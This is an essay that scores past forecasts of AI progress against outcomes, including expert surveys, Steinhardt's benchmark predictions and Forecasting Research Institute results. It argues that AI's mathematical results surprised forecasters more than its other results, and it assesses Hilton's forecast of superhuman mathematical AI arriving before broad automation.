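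OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years after the forecast, not 27. Even if people helped that system more than the question allows, most of the October results came from a single prompt, and they included many well-known open problems. The forecast dates for the machine-learning paper and the wiring could still be about right.

These dates are inconsistent, however. Respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, three years before the date given for solving a Millennium Prize problem. Different people answered the two questions, but a machine that can do every task can also solve that problem. Changing the wording from every task to every occupation also moved the date from 2047 to 2116. The late dates for mathematics probably come more from a general feeling that it is very hard than from any calculation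 of how long AI would need.

### Scoring the surveys

Levermore (2023) checked some of the 2016 forecasts against what had happened by early 2023. He judged that the researchers had expected nine of the milestones to happen by then, and that ten had happened. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the researchers did only slightly better than that. The two mathematical milestones made little difference to the score, because hardly anyone expected them so soon.

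Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 answers with those from a 2022 repeat of the survey. The table gives his median dates. Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently, so their dates differ slightly from his. The last column updates his results.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems, including thinking of them | 2066 | 2037 | AI proves such theorems, but people still choose most of them |
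| Matching the best Putnam contestants | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| A good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |

The 2016 researchers were about 25 years too pessimistic about the Putnam, exactly right about the essay, and at least four years too optimistic about laundry. They got the order wrong, expecting robots to fold laundry three decades before AI could win the Putnam.

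By 2022 forecasters had become much more optimistic about mathematics. The expected date for AI to prove publishable theorems had moved 29 years earlier, and the date for the Putnam competition 24 years earlier. These were the two largest changes on the list, and forecasts for most other milestones had moved later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the same tendency in the 2025 journal version of the later surveys. The dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016.

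Ordinary conversation was the greatest surprise for the researchers surveyed in 2022, whereas mathematics had been the greatest for those surveyed in 2016. The 2022 researchers thought AI was ten years from giving good answers to questions with no definite answer, but ChatGPT gave them about three months later. They expected the Putnam milestone in about five years, and it took about three and a half.

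Alexander found that the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which it did. They expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds before anything else, and it still hadn't when he wrote. We should therefore give little weight to their putting mathematics last.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of a score on a particular test by a particular date are easier to grade. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, published forecasts that he had commissioned from experienced forecasters. They predicted the best AI scores by the end of June 2022 on several tests, including these three:

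| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of high-school contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, are a fairer way to compare these errors than percentage points, because rising from 90% to 95% is usually harder than rising from 50% to 55%. The odds were about 7 times what forecasters expected on MATH and about 1.6 times what they expected on MMLU. On the altered pictures, they were about 16% lower than expected. This is the clearest case of mathematics surprising forecasters more than other subjects did, though it covers only three tests and less than a year.

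Early in 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, gave at least 16%. Both thought a gold medal was unlikely, but AI won one in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, that result favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by about two to one, which is fairly weak evidence. Their exchange included no comparable question about office work.

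The Forecasting Research Institute asked many more people. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other subjects, and experts on AI predicted the Olympiad gold and scores on three tests. When the institute graded the answers in 2025, it reported the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
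|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters gave the two mathematical outcomes an average probability of 6% and the other two 14%. The experts gave them 15% and 34%. The mathematical results surprised both groups more. But MMLU surprised the superforecasters slightly more than MATH did, so the difference depends heavily on the Olympiad and QuALITY. With only four outcomes, the difference could easily be due to the institute's choice of tests.

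In 2025 the institute started a regular panel of AI experts. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. That is about 6% a year if the chance is constant. The experts probably expected it to be lower at first, so a solution in 2026 must have surprised most of them. The same panel expected people to use generative AI for 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. We can't score that forecast yet, so we can't compare how wrong the experts were about mathematics and about work.

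### What we can learn from a surprise

Suppose forecasters expect AI to need 40 years to learn to prove theorems and 10 years to learn bookkeeping, and it learns both in 10. Only the progress in mathematics surprises them, although both took equally long. Or suppose they expect 40 years for proving theorems and 20 for bookkeeping, but AI learns everything four times as fast as they expect. It learns bookkeeping in five years and proving in ten, so mathematics arrives 30 years early and bookkeeping only 15, even though bookkeeping was easier.

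A surprise is therefore evidence about what the forecasters believed. If AI had surprised them equally in every field, its results in mathematics would show only that they had underestimated AI. If it surprised them more in mathematics, they had underestimated it more there than in other fields, but mathematics still might not be the easiest to automate. To find out, we need to know when AI actually reached the milestones in each field.

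The contrast with laundry is more informative than the size of any error, because AI reached the two milestones in the opposite order to what the researchers expected in 2016. This suggests that they relied too much on how hard people find a task when judging how hard it would be for AI, as Moravec would have predicted. But laundry is physical work, and none of these exercises included a graded forecast about accounting or management, so they provide almost no evidence about whether mathematics is easier to automate than office work.

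### People who saw it coming

Some people did expect AI to master mathematics early. In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted a superhuman AI mathematician by 2029. The writer L Rudolf L made an even more accurate forecast, which is quoted in a reply to Hilton's post *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. In the scenario, published in February 2025, AI uses a huge amount of computing to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 or 2026, with little immediate effect outside mathematics. The scenario credited Google DeepMind instead of OpenAI but was otherwise very close to what happened. People publish many scenarios, though, and readers tend to remember the ones that come true.

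Leading mathematicians were more cautious. After AlphaProof's silver medal, Epoch AI asked several of them when AI would be able to do research. Richard Borcherds guessed that it would overtake people in about ten years. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, and expected a long period of collaboration first. The October results suggest that Tao was too cautious about proving theorems, but he may still be right if research includes choosing the questions.

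Borcherds also thought that AI was close to being able to formalize a great deal of human mathematics, and it has since formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Hilton similarly predicted that translating mathematics into formal language was not far beyond the models of 2025. He also thought progress might slow for a while, but there has been no sign of that.

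### How Hilton's forecast is doing

Hilton thought vastly superhuman mathematical AI might arrive between about 2029 and 2033. He defined it as AI that could formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, anything a mathematician could have settled in about ten years. We can compare AI with that definition, but we can't calculate a Brier score because he gave no probability.

AI has come surprisingly close to this in little more than a year, but hasn't clearly reached it. The Riemann hypothesis took months of work with an expert, and the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents 88 hours. Those problems may have been too hard for any person to solve in ten years, in which case Hilton's definition doesn't require AI to solve them. Each of the October results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is close to his time limit. But the model succeeded on only 372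 of about 4,000 problems, and not all of those were full solutions or had formal proofs.

The meaning of that success rate depends on how many of the problems a person could have solved in ten years. If a person could have solved one in ten, the model solved nearly as many as Hilton's definition requires, but if a person could have solved one in three, the model should have solved more than 1,300. Nobody knows which fraction is closer to the truth. The second round of First Proof avoids this difficulty because people had already solved all ten problems. A system that met Hilton's definition should have solved nearly all of them, but the four systems together solved seven. A larger test of the same kind, using unpublished theorems that took people years to prove, would show how much of the gap newer models have closed.

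The other half of Hilton's forecast was that AI might then still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs for several years. This is almost entirely untested. AI's present weaknesses at office work are equally consistent with a lag of several years and a much shorter one.

Hilton's post left out the possibility of AI speeding up AI research. One person who replied warned that this might matter a great deal, because fully automating the engineering side of that research could make AI progress about three times as fast. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that this possibility is no longer safe to leave out. If AI takes over most office work in 2027, Hilton may have been wrong about the lag, or faster research may have shortened it.

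His lag of two to five years or more also starts only when AI becomes vastly superhuman at mathematics. If that happened in late 2026, the lag would last until at least late 2028.
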